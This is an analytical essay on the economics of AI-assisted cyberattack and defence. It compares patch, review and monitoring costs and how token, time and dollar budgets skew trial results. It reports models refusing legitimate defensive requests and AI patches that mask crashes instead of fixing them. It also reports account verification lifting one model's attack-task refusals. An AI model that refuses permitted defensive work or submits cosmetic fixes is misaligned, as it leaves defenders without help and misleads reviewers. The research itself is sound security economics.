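Few people could carry out an expert intrusion, and they had richer targets than a software company with 50 employees. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity" and predicts that it will ease as models take over steps that used to need experts.

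How far it weakens depends on the stages that agents haven't taken over. Suppose a gang has 100 hours of staff time a month, and each victim takes 20 hours of negotiating and laundering. The gang can handle five victims a month whether a break-in costs $2,500 or $168. If break-ins become almost free, its best plan is to break into many companies and pursue the five that would pay most, so a small firm might be broken into more often and still never receive a demand. Small targets become fully worthwhile only when cashing out gets cheaper too. Stealing from smart contracts already comes close to this, because the exploit itself takes the money.

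## What defenders spend on people, models and repairs

An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, but a defender who learns of the same flaw still has to get it fixed and install the fix on every affected machine. People do much of that work. Defenders also have to pay to watch their networks for intruders, even when there are none.

### What an hour of work costs

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, the median security analyst in the United States earned $129,180 a year in May 2025, or $62.11 an hour. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $75,090 and the highest-paid tenth more than $199,850. The people who write and test fixes earn about the same, with a median of $134,040 a year, or $64.44 an hour, according to the bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

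An hour of work costs the employer more than the hourly wage. These wages assume 2,080 paid hours a year, but holidays, sickness and training might leave 1,800 hours of actual work. Benefits, payroll taxes, equipment and management might add 40% to the salary. On those assumptions,

> full hourly cost = annual salary × 1.4 ÷ 1,800

which comes to about $100 for the median analyst and $104 for the median developer. The official figures cover wages only, so the overhead is a guess. With 25% overhead and 2,080 hours, the analyst would cost $78. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, assume $100 to $250 an hour for experts who check reports of flaws, so $100 is a cautious figure. The $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues used in 2024 to price a human attacker is less than the median analyst's wage today, even before overhead.

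### From a report to an installed repair

A flaw passes through six steps before a defender is rid of it.

| Step | People's time | Models and computing | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Setting up and supervising the search | Every run, including those that find nothing | The developer, a large customer or an outside researcher |
| Checking the report | Perhaps half an hour to two hours per report | Small, if a model reproduces the problem | Whoever receives the report |
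| Writing a fix | Little if a model writes it, otherwise hours or days | A few dollars | The developer |
| Testing and reviewing it | About 45 minutes in one experiment, probably more in practice | Building the program and running its tests | The developer |
| Releasing it | Preparing versions and warning users | Small | The developer |
| Installing it | Some work in every organisation | Small | Every user |

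For much open-source software, "the developer" is a volunteer maintainer, who pays in unpaid hours.

The half-hour to two hours for checking is an assumption that Pesoli and colleagues make, not a measurement. They point out that public accounts of AI bug-hunting rarely disclose how long the recipients spent, and they ask future reports to include it. Their assumption is still useful for seeing how bad reports raise the price of good ones:

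> checking cost per real flaw = hours per report × hourly cost ÷ share of reports that are real

In early 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of possible flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each accepted flaw. (The reports came with test cases and suggested patches, which probably kept the time per report down.)

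The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool used by billions of devices, had a much worse ratio. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, as people submitted errors that AI had invented. If each report took an hour to check at $100 an hour, the cost per valid report would have tripled, from about $670 to $2,000. The project stopped paying bounties. The reports have since improved, but curl's founder says the maintainers now spend "multiple hours a day" on good ones. At the same rate, three hours every working day would cost about $75,000 a year. Better reports cost less per real flaw, but each one also requires a repair.

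Testing a fix takes computing as well as labour. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines of code. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, one team allowed its system 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark used up most of that time before the system could test anything.

Installing patches is the slowest step in some industries. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* cites an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that ran the challenge with DARPA, who said healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Those figures include waiting time, so they can't be converted into hours of labour. But a hospital may stay exposed for more than a year after someone has paid for the fix.

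### A two-dollar patch with two hours of review

In *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of what it takes to review a model's patches. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the 63 flaws the organisers had planted for the final. For each flaw, the agent received an input that triggered it and a report of the resulting crash. The agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run.

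Software then built each patched program, confirmed that the input no longer triggered the flaw, and tested the program's normal functions. The agent produced patches that passed these checks for 53 of the 63 flaws. Experts who read the patches rejected them for 20 of those 53 flaws. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed the program's behaviour in ways that the tests didn't cover. One stopped a crash by deleting a call that released memory, so the program would slowly have used more and more memory.

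The model use cost $119.53 in total, and the expert checking took one person-week. In the table based on these results, the first column assumes two hours of review per patch, and the second divides a 40-hour week among the 53 flaws.

| | Two hours of review | The experiment's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Model use per patch that passed the tests | $2.26 | $2.26 |
| Review at $100 an hour | $200 | $75 |
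| Total per patch | $202 | $78 |
| Cost per correct patch (33 of 53) | $325 | $125 |

The two-hour figure is probably closer to what a company would pay, because the researchers only had to judge whether the patches were correct, not release them or answer for the consequences. In both columns, people account for at least 97% of the cost. Halving the price of the model would save less than $2 per correct patch, while halving a two-hour review would save about $160.

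The experiment used models from around the time of the competition, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Even if 95% of the patches were correct, each would still cost $213 with two hours of review. Costs would fall much further only if reviewers could work faster or safely skip some patches. Skipping review is risky because an attacker could submit a patch that contains a new flaw. Happe and colleagues cite research in which automated defences caught only about 62% of such attempts.

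An attacker who spends $2 on an exploit usually avoids this expense, and seldom cares whether the rest of the program still behaves properly.

### What the AI Cyber Challenge paid for

Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's challenge in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched for flaws in 53 challenges based on real open-source programs, proved that the flaws existed and wrote patches. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

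DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, submitting a patch in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, since a patch could pass the automatic tests and still be wrong.

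DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task". In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA's programme manager, Carney, counts a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle that links these together as a task, so the figure is not the price of a patch alone. He puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on models.

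Even as a cost per success, $152 is hard to reconcile with the later data. At that rate, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and their accuracy rates suggest that about 430 were correct. That works out to $835 per correct submission. Duplicates may explain much of the difference, because one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

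Zhang and colleagues' figures also allow an estimate of what each team spent per correct patch.

| Team | Total spending | Spending on models | Correct patches | Total spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 31 of 37 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 19 of 24 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 20 of 63 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 14 of 60 | $5,400 |
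| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 11 of 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 3 of 4 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |
| All teams | $355,500 | $78,800 | 99 of 202 | $3,600 |

The last column is far higher than the cost of Claude Code's patches because it includes the teams' cost of finding the flaws, whereas Claude Code was given proof of each one. Breakdowns also affected some teams' figures. A software bug stopped 42-b3yond-6ug from submitting most of its patches, and Lacrosse's system crashed early in the final.

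More than three-quarters of the money went on computing rather than models. All seven teams used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Fuzzing needs many processors but no language model. A defender's budget based only on tokens would leave out this computing expense.

The table leaves out the cost of reviewing patches. Theori spent the least per correct patch, but two-thirds of its patches were wrong. If each submission takes two hours to review at $100 an hour, Theori's cost per correct patch rises from $1,600 to $2,200, close to Trail of Bits' $2,300 with review included, and if each takes three hours, Trail of Bits is cheaper.

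Together, the seven teams repaired 43 different planted flaws and about a dozen real ones, spending roughly $6,500 per flaw. That figure overestimates what a single system would cost per flaw, because several teams often paid to repair the same one. It also leaves out the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

### Why monitoring costs add up by the hour

Defenders pay for repairs by the flaw, but they pay for monitoring by the hour because they don't know when an attack will come. Computers on a network continuously log events, such as a user signing in or a program starting, and a person or an automated system has to decide which events matter.

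*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it would cost for a language model to read every event on a test network. The network produced 167 events a second, averaging 1,400 tokens each, or about 234,000 tokens a second. At Claude Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million input tokens, reading them all would cost about $4,200 an hour, or $37 million a year.

Their own system filters events before the model reads them. Small programs, each looking for a particular kind of suspicious activity, group related events and write a short summary. Fixed rules respond to clear signs of attack, and the model considers the ambiguous ones. The cost estimate assumes the model reads one summary a minute, using about 625 input tokens and 31 output tokens for each.

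The table compares both approaches with paying one analyst at a time $100 an hour to watch the network. The middle row uses the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over AISI's hardened network.

| Period | Opus 4.7 reads every event | Opus 4.7 reads filtered summaries | One analyst on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $4,200 | $0.23 | $100 |
| A 15.4-hour attack | $65,000 | $3.60 | $1,540 |
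| One year | $37 million | $2,000 | $876,000 |

Filtering cuts the model bill by a factor of about 18,000. The unfiltered figure is partly hypothetical because Opus 4.7 could read only 63,000 tokens a second. It would have needed about half an hour to read the tokens from an eight-minute attack.

Filtering also improved the decisions. Boboila and colleagues tested a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, on the same attack with and without filtering, and recorded its decisions instead of carrying them out. Without filtering, 18 of the 469 actions it chose were correct, and 313 would have cut off the defender's own machine. With filtering, it chose four actions, and all of them were correct.

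The $2,000 figure is probably too low for a real company. In that test, the model made 23 calls in seven minutes, about three times the assumed rate. At that rate, Opus 4.7 would cost nearly $7,000 a year, and the test network had only ten office machines. The figure also excludes the cost of building and maintaining the filters, storing the logs, each in-depth investigation of an alert, and paying people to carry out steps the system can only recommend, such as changing an administrator's password. A filter may also discard the only trace of an attack, and a trial with seven scripted attacks can't show how often that would happen. Still, the extra costs would have to be enormous to bring the total near $37 million.

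Attackers pay mostly per attempt. The median successful run on AISI's network cost $168, and an attacker who takes a month off spends almost nothing on models in that time. If monitoring costs m an hour for H hours, during which the network faces A attacks, then

> monitoring cost per attack = m × H ÷ A

Keeping an analyst on duty all year at $100 an hour costs $876,000, which is $87,600 per attack if the network faces ten attacks and $876 if it faces 1,000. A trial that counts the defender's costs only from the start of an attack leaves out the hours spent waiting for one. If the network faced a single 15.4-hour attack that year, the trial would count only $1,540 of the $876,000.

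A security company that watches 50 networks from one control room can lower the cost per network by dividing the analyst's salary among them, as long as the networks don't all need help at once.

### Whether repair is now the scarce resource

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made repair, rather than discovery, the main limit on how many flaws defenders can remove. Models can read code and produce reports of possible flaws at little cost. Someone who knows the software then has to confirm each report, check the fix and release it, and the number of such people doesn't grow when the number of reports does. The cost of an accepted fix is

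> (finding + checking + preparing the fix + maintainers' review and release) ÷ number of flaws accepted

If models cut only the first term, the others soon make up most of the total.

Suppose a project's maintainers have 100 hours a month for security. A report takes one hour to check, one report in five is real, and each real flaw takes another five hours to fix, so the average report takes two hours. If 30 reports arrive, the maintainers can deal with all of them in 60 hours and fix six flaws. If 300 arrive, they get through 50, fix ten flaws and leave 250 reports unread. Ten times as many reports lead to less than twice as many fixes.

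If the senders check their reports first and attach tested patches, so that every report is real and takes two hours to review and release, the same 100 hours produce 50 fixes. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want whoever finds a flaw to pay for checking it and preparing a fix before contacting the maintainers. They propose measuring success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time rather than the number of reports.

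A long list of unfixed flaws can seem to support them. Suppose an AI company has reported 5,000 flaws to maintainers, and its public list marks only 200 (4%) as fixed.

But that percentage depends on when the reports arrived, so it doesn't show how quickly maintainers work. If another company sent 1,000 reports a month and maintainers fixed every one after three months, 3,000 would always be open even though none was neglected. Counts from two dates would show whether the backlog was growing. Some fixes may also go unrecorded, and some reported flaws may not be worth fixing soon.

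Pesoli and colleagues cite the security firm VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Maintainers could concentrate on those flaws if they could identify them in advance, but they often find out too late. Of the flaws first seen being exploited in 2025, 29% were exploited on or before the day they were published.

Firefox is the best counterexample. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. If each fix took four hours, the monthly total rose from 86 hours to about 1,700, which would occupy 11 people full-time and cost about $170,000. Mozilla could handle the twentyfold increase because it had paid engineers, existing test systems and help from Anthropic.

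The argument is therefore much stronger for volunteer projects than for well-funded companies, because a volunteer with a full-time job can't add more hours, whereas a company can hire reviewers or move engineers from other work, though perhaps not quickly. Published cases make repair look easier than it is, because organisations tend to publicise campaigns that succeeded. The balance could shift again if models become reliable enough for maintainers to accept some patches with little review.

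### Spreading the cost of a shared fix

Comparing the price of one exploit with the price of one repair makes defence look worse than it is when many organisations use the same software. The developers repair the flaw once, and everyone who installs the new version benefits. If finding, fixing and releasing costs F, n organisations use the software, and each spends I on installing the update, then

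> cost per organisation = F ÷ n + I

Suppose 10,000 organisations equally share the $5,000 cost of producing a repair, and each spends one hour installing it at $100 an hour. Each organisation's share of the repair is 50 cents, and its installation costs $100. Charging a single defender the full $5,000 would overstate its share of the repair by a factor of 10,000.

Attackers can spread their costs too, by using one exploit against many victims. A fix protects everyone who has installed it, but an attacker may still profit from those who haven't. Healthcare organisations take 491 days to patch, which gives attackers plenty of time.

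Spreading the cost of the repair also doesn't reduce the cost of installing it. In the example, the 10,000 organisations together spend $1 million on installing a $5,000 repair. Automatic updates can cut that sharply, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment. For widely used software, reducing installation costs may therefore save defenders more than reducing the cost of patches.

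The formula also doesn't determine who pays F. Each of the 10,000 organisations would gain from a fix that costs them 50 cents each, but each can wait for another to fund it, and the cost often falls on a maintainer whom none of them pays. Pesoli and colleagues think companies have enough at stake to act anyway. They suggest that companies look for vulnerabilities in the open-source software they depend on, confirm what they find and send the maintainers tested patches. A company that would lose $50,000 in a break-in could justify spending the whole $5,000 itself if the fix lowered its chance of a break-in by more than ten percentage points.

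Some flaws affect only one company. A company with a flaw in a payroll system it wrote itself, or one that gives the wrong people access to its cloud storage, can't share the repair cost with anyone, so n is 1 and it pays the full $5,100.

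## How equal dollars, equal tokens and equal hours give different results

Many trials limit attackers and defenders by tokens or time rather than dollars. Changing the unit can change which side does better, even if the agents and targets stay the same.

### What each unit leaves free

A token limit caps how much text each side's model can read and write, but not the model's size or its price per token. It therefore tends to favour the side with the larger, more expensive model.

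Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million reasoning tokens in total, while Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million. On one probability problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer, but GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash about 12,300. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, only GPT-5.2 would have succeeded.

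These differences don't average out over many tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares eight models on 500 software repairs. The models that used the most tokens on repairs every model completed also used the most on repairs every model failed, so heavy token use seems to be a trait of the model rather than the task. Equal token limits would therefore handicap the same models every time. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which ranks agents at board games by both dollars and tokens, states that token counts "do not represent equal compute across models".

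A time limit fixes how long the contest lasts but not how many agents each side can run. In November 2026 a former NSA hacker, David Kennedy, described an attack on one of his customers in which more than 30 kinds of agent probed the company's systems at once. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, he said the agents got in, stole data and encrypted the company's files in 14 minutes. Nobody has confirmed his account, and the company is unnamed. If 30 agents each worked for the full 14 minutes, they did seven hours of work in total, and a 15-minute limit would have allowed all of it.

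A dollar limit accounts for both the price of the model and the number of agents, because a side that runs ten agents has to pay for all ten. Prices go out of date, but *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) addresses this by repricing old token logs.

Equal dollars often favour the side with the cheaper tokens, but not always. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, yet it cost 22% more across all the tasks because it generated many more tokens.

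### An example in which the verdict reverses

Suppose an attacking agent runs on a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens, and a defending agent runs on one that costs $5 per million. Testers measure the agents separately, by counting the systems the attacker breaks into and the systems the defender repairs. Every run uses its whole budget.

With 10 million tokens per run, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time and the defender 50%. The testers report that defence is ahead by 10 points, but they spent $5 on each attacker run and $50 on each defender run.

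If each side gets $50 instead, nothing changes for the defender, but the attacker can now use 100 million tokens. Success rates in hacking tests tend to rise by a steady number of points with each doubling of the budget. If that number is 6, the attacker's new success rate is

> 40 + 6 × log₂(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 60%

Attack is now ahead by 10 points, but a price gap smaller than tenfold could also have put it ahead. The attacker needs 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, doublings to catch up, so it leads whenever the defender's tokens cost more than about 3.2 times as much as its own. The prices of OpenAI's own models differ by far more than that.

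Now suppose the testers limit both sides to one hour, and an agent uses 10 million tokens in that time. With one agent on each side, the result is the same as with equal tokens. But the attacker could also spend $50 to run ten agents for the hour. If their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). But if the agent always breaks into the same 40% of systems and never into the others, ten copies still succeed only 40% of the time. Real agents should fall somewhere in between, because success depends partly on the system's difficulty and partly on luck.

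| Rule | Attacker uses | Defender uses | Attacker succeeds | Defender succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens each | 10 million tokens, $5 | 10 million tokens, $50 | 40% | 50% |
| $50 each | 100 million tokens, $50 | 10 million tokens, $50 | 60% | 50% |
| One hour each, one agent per side | 10 million tokens, $5 | 10 million tokens, $50 | 40% | 50% |
| One hour each, ten attacking agents | 100 million tokens, $50 | 10 million tokens, $50 | Between 40% and 99% | 50% |

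The defender could run ten agents too, for $500, but might gain less from them. Only one of the ten attackers needs to get in, while ten agents repairing the same server may undo each other's changes.

### A dollar cap on attack and on defence

The example assumed that extra money raises the attacker's success rate, and the defender received no extra money. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues tried to measure whether money helps the two sides equally.

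The attack tasks were the 39 capture-the-flag puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. The defence tasks were 31 questions about two staged incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Agents had to answer them by searching the company's logs with Splunk, a widely used log-search program. Each agent attempted every puzzle and question three times, in most cases with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. On the defence questions, the cap covered spending on paid tools as well as tokens. The results for an 80-cent cap come from replaying the same runs, as explained earlier.

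| Model | Attack, $0.80 cap | Attack, full run | Gain | Defence, $0.80 cap | Defence, full run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points | 73.0% | 73.0% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points | 74.1% | 81.0% | 6.9 points |

The defensive scores are shares of the available points, and the gains were calculated from unrounded figures. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained 4 points on defence. Its attack runs were capped at 75 cents, so they couldn't show a gain above 80.

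Kassianik and colleagues conclude that money pays for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start on the puzzles, but on the log questions it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the key piece of evidence. Opus 4.8 had the best defensive score with 603 tool calls over all its runs, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 21 points lower.

The gains in the table are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Opus 4.8 gained more on attack, but it already had 91% of the defensive points for under 80 cents a question, so it could gain at most 9 percentage points there. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, but it had almost no room to improve on attack. Each model gained less on the side where it was already close to the maximum, which would happen even if money were equally useful for attack and defence.

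DeepSeek v4 Flash had room to improve on both sides but gained only on attack, which makes it the best evidence for the claim. Kassianik and colleagues also reran its defensive test with the cap doubled to $4.20. The score rose by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9. But the agent hardly used the extra money, and the total bill fell from $43.50 to $39.29. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of 93 runs under the lower cap and 14 of 93 under the higher one. The experiment therefore shows that a higher cap didn't help this agent, but not that more spending wouldn't help.

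If the two sides respond differently to money, which one leads at equal dollars can depend on the amount. Going from 80 cents to $2.10 is 1.4 doublings, so the three models in the table gained roughly 14, 7 and 2 points per doubling of spending on attack, and 2, 0 and 5 on defence. In the invented example, if the attacker gains 6 points per doubling and the defender only 2, the attacker leads by 60% to 50% at $50 each, as before. At $5 each, the attacker drops to 40% and the defender only to 43%, so the defender leads. The two sides are level at about $9 each.

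### Problems with the costs and the answers

The published cost per solve is probably about three times too high, because the bill seems to cover all three attempts at each puzzle while the number of solves covers only one. Opus 4.8's bill of $94.58, spread over all 117 runs, comes to 81 cents a run. If about three runs in four succeeded, each solve cost roughly $1.10.

The defensive totals seem to have the same problem. DeepSeek v4 Pro's total was $71.82, but 31 questions capped at $2.10 each would cost at most $65.10. Spending on paid tools outside the cap could also explain the excess. If both sets of totals cover three attempts, the ratio of attack costs to defence costs is still correct, even though the individual figures are not.

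Some models may also have known the answers already, which is harder to correct for. Splunk published the logs and questions years ago, so they could be in the models' training data. Kassianik and colleagues checked this by asking the questions without giving the models any tools or access to the logs. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still got between 50% and 55% of the points. Claude Fable 5 and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, got between 13% and 18%.

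Answering from memory costs almost nothing, so contamination makes defence look both more effective and cheaper than it is. Contamination could also help explain why Opus 4.8 gained so little from a larger budget. It can't explain all the results, because Fable 5 scored 15% without tools and 88% with them, and most of that difference must come from investigating the logs.

For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt also gave the agents the correct answers to earlier questions about the same incident, which a real investigator wouldn't have. When Kassianik and colleagues gave those answers to models without tools, Sol's score rose from 50.5% to 77.2%.

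Most importantly, the attack puzzles have no connection to the company in the logs used for the defence tasks, and solving one doesn't make any log question harder. If a model solves 86% of the puzzles and earns 73% of the defensive points, the 13-point difference therefore doesn't measure an advantage for attackers. Readers can still compare how each score changes with the budget, which was the main thing Kassianik and colleagues wanted to learn.

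### When a model refuses the task

Commercial models often refuse requests that look like hacking, and a refused run counts as a failure whatever its budget. In Kassianik and colleagues' attack tests, Fable 5 refused all 117 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%.

About two weeks later, they reran the GPT-5.6 models from an account that had passed the first level of OpenAI's identity check for security work.

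| Model | Attack, before | Attack, after | Defence, before | Defence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Someone who wrongly subtracted one score from the other would have called Sol a far better defender in the first test and a better attacker in the second. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, since the provider's systems may also have changed between the runs. That caution seems right. All three models lost 12 to 14 points on defence, where they had rarely refused anything, so something else probably differed in the later runs.

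Refusals distort a success rate much more than they distort a cost per success. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at $1 each and half of them succeed, so that each success costs $2. If the model refuses 90 of the runs immediately, at almost no cost, the other ten cost $10 and produce about five successes. The success rate falls from 50% to 5%, but the cost per success is still about $2. (This assumes that the model refuses at random. If it refuses the hardest tasks, the cost per success falls, and if it refuses halfway through a run, the cost rises.)

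Real attackers can also switch models. The open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 86.3% of the puzzles, one percentage point less than Sol did after verification. Sol's 9.4% reflects one provider's policy towards one account rather than the ability of AI attackers.

Models also refuse requests from defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that students had made to three models while defending live systems in a US college competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, even though every request was legitimate. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software. The models refused more often when students said they were authorised defenders (21.8% compared with 11.6%), possibly because attackers often say the same thing.

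The three models date from 2024, so these rates are not a guide to current systems, but the pattern across tasks may have lasted longer. Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, which is also the only defensive work in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, where even Fable 5 refused in only 5 of 93 runs. Agents asked to harden a server might have refused more often. If so, refusals could weaken the defender in a contest too, and defenders may be less free than attackers to switch to a model that never refuses, because their employers choose the tools.

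### Twenty-three contests against the clock

In 2025, Balassone and colleagues ran 23 fifteen-minute matches in which attackers and defenders competed directly, with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. Each match had two teams, and each team both attacked and defended, so there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

The attackers gained entry in 13 attempts (28.3%), and the defenders repaired at least one flaw in 25 (54.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But attackers and defenders can both succeed on the same machine. On one named Jaeden, both teams repaired a flaw and both teams' attackers still got in.

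Balassone and colleagues therefore applied two stricter definitions of a successful defence.

| Outcome | Attempts | Rate | Compared with entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains entry | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | Defence significantly ahead |
| Repairs a flaw and keeps services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | No significant difference |
| Does both and suffers no intrusion | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | No significant difference |

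More than half of the repairs no longer count as successful when services must also stay up. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

With only 46 attempts on each side, the contests could easily have missed a substantial lead for the attackers, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the sides were equal. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers' under the definition that requires full availability, and from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers' under the strictest definition.

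The matches may also not have shown how much the defenders contributed. In a few cases where an attacker failed to get in, it was unclear whether a repair had stopped it, it had tried the wrong thing, or it had done little. Running the same attackers against undefended machines would have helped distinguish these explanations. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw, most often because neither team captured a flag or lost any availability.

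The time limit affected the two roles differently. An attacker had to find a flaw, get in, locate the first flag and then gain full control to reach the second. Thirteen attackers got in, six captured the first flag and one captured the second. A defender started with the administrator's password and could score a repair with a single change. The clock also kept running while agents waited on the model provider's rate limits.

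### What it would take to price those contests

Model use cost about $4.50 per team per match. Balassone and colleagues published costs for each team but not for each agent, so nobody can tell how much of that went on attack. The missing split decides which job was cheaper. If a share a of the spending went on attack, then across all 46 attempts, at a total cost of about $207,

> cost per entry = 207a ÷ 13
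>
> cost per repair = 207(1 − a) ÷ 25

If attack and defense spent the same amount, an entry cost about $8 and a repair about $4. If attack took a quarter of the money, an entry cost about $4 and a repair about $6. The two costs are equal when attack takes 34% of the spending. If a repair counts only when services stay fully available, the number of repairs falls from 25 to 11, and an entry costs less than a repair as long as attack takes less than 54% of the spending.

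Token counts can't substitute for cost data, because teams that used more tokens didn't always pay more. On a machine named Snowbell, one team used about 220,000 tokens and paid $7.72. On Jaeden, one team used about 526,000 tokens of the same model and paid $3.56. Caching might account for some of this difference, but the published counts don't list cached tokens separately. Three of the 46 teams have no cost data.

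A full account of costs would also include people's time. The researchers sometimes had to redirect an agent, for example when it kept failing to open a connection with a particular tool. At $100 an hour, five minutes of guidance costs over $8, more than most teams spent on the model in a whole match.

### The best use of each unit

Tokens work best for comparing one model in two roles, as in these contests. Both sides then have the same prices and count tokens the same way, so neither factor can bias the result, and it stays valid when the provider changes its prices. If Claude Sonnet 4 had attacked and defended with a million tokens in each role, the outcome would have given some evidence of how difficult the two jobs are for that model.

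Hours are the right unit when the outcome depends on who acts first. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to spread beyond the first machine they entered, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Another security company, ReliaQuest, puts the average at 34 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports ReliaQuest's claim that defenders using AI agents contain an intrusion in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours by hand. ReliaQuest sells such agents, so its four-minute figure may be optimistic. Still, a defender who needs 16 hours is usually far too late to stop the attacker from spreading.

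A dollar budget would hide differences in response speed. One company might spend $50 on an agent that isolates an infected machine within minutes, while another might spend $50 on half an hour of an analyst's time the next morning. Only the first would have stopped the intruder. A time limit also has to start at the right moment. In the attack that Kennedy described, the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, whereas the defenders in the fifteen-minute matches knew from the start that they were under attack. A time limit also needs a limit on spending or the number of agents, because otherwise the richer side can run more agents.

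Of the three units, only dollars can support an economic claim, such as that AI has made break-ins affordable for small criminal groups or that a company can afford to keep them out. Judging either claim from a success rate at 10 million tokens requires knowing what those tokens cost. Dollar budgets can also include expenses that have no token count, such as an analyst's time, a rented server or the $1.29 for a domain's ownership history. They also make it possible to compare two sides that use different models, as real attackers and defenders usually will.

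## Whether equal dollars are a fair basis for saying who has the advantage

Real attackers and defenders rarely spend the same amount, so a trial with equal dollar budgets may never match a real contest. Such a trial is still useful because neither side can win by being richer, so the result reflects what a dollar buys in attack and in defence. A trial with realistic budgets better predicts who would win in practice, but it doesn't show whether a defence succeeded because it was good or because more money was spent on it.

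The two comparisons can even point in opposite directions, as in these invented figures.

| | Before AI | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success when each side spends $1,000 | 20% | 30% |
| What real attackers spend on a system | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| What real defenders spend on it | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Success of real attacks | 12% | 8% |

At equal dollars, AI has given attackers a net advantage, because the same money gets them in more often. Under realistic spending, fewer attacks succeed than before, but only because defenders now spend two and a half times as much. It could therefore be true both that AI favours attackers and that systems have become safer, so anyone who claims a net advantage has to say which comparison they mean. An insurer forecasting next year's break-ins needs the last row, while a laboratory testing whether a new model helps attackers more than defenders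 per dollar needs the first.

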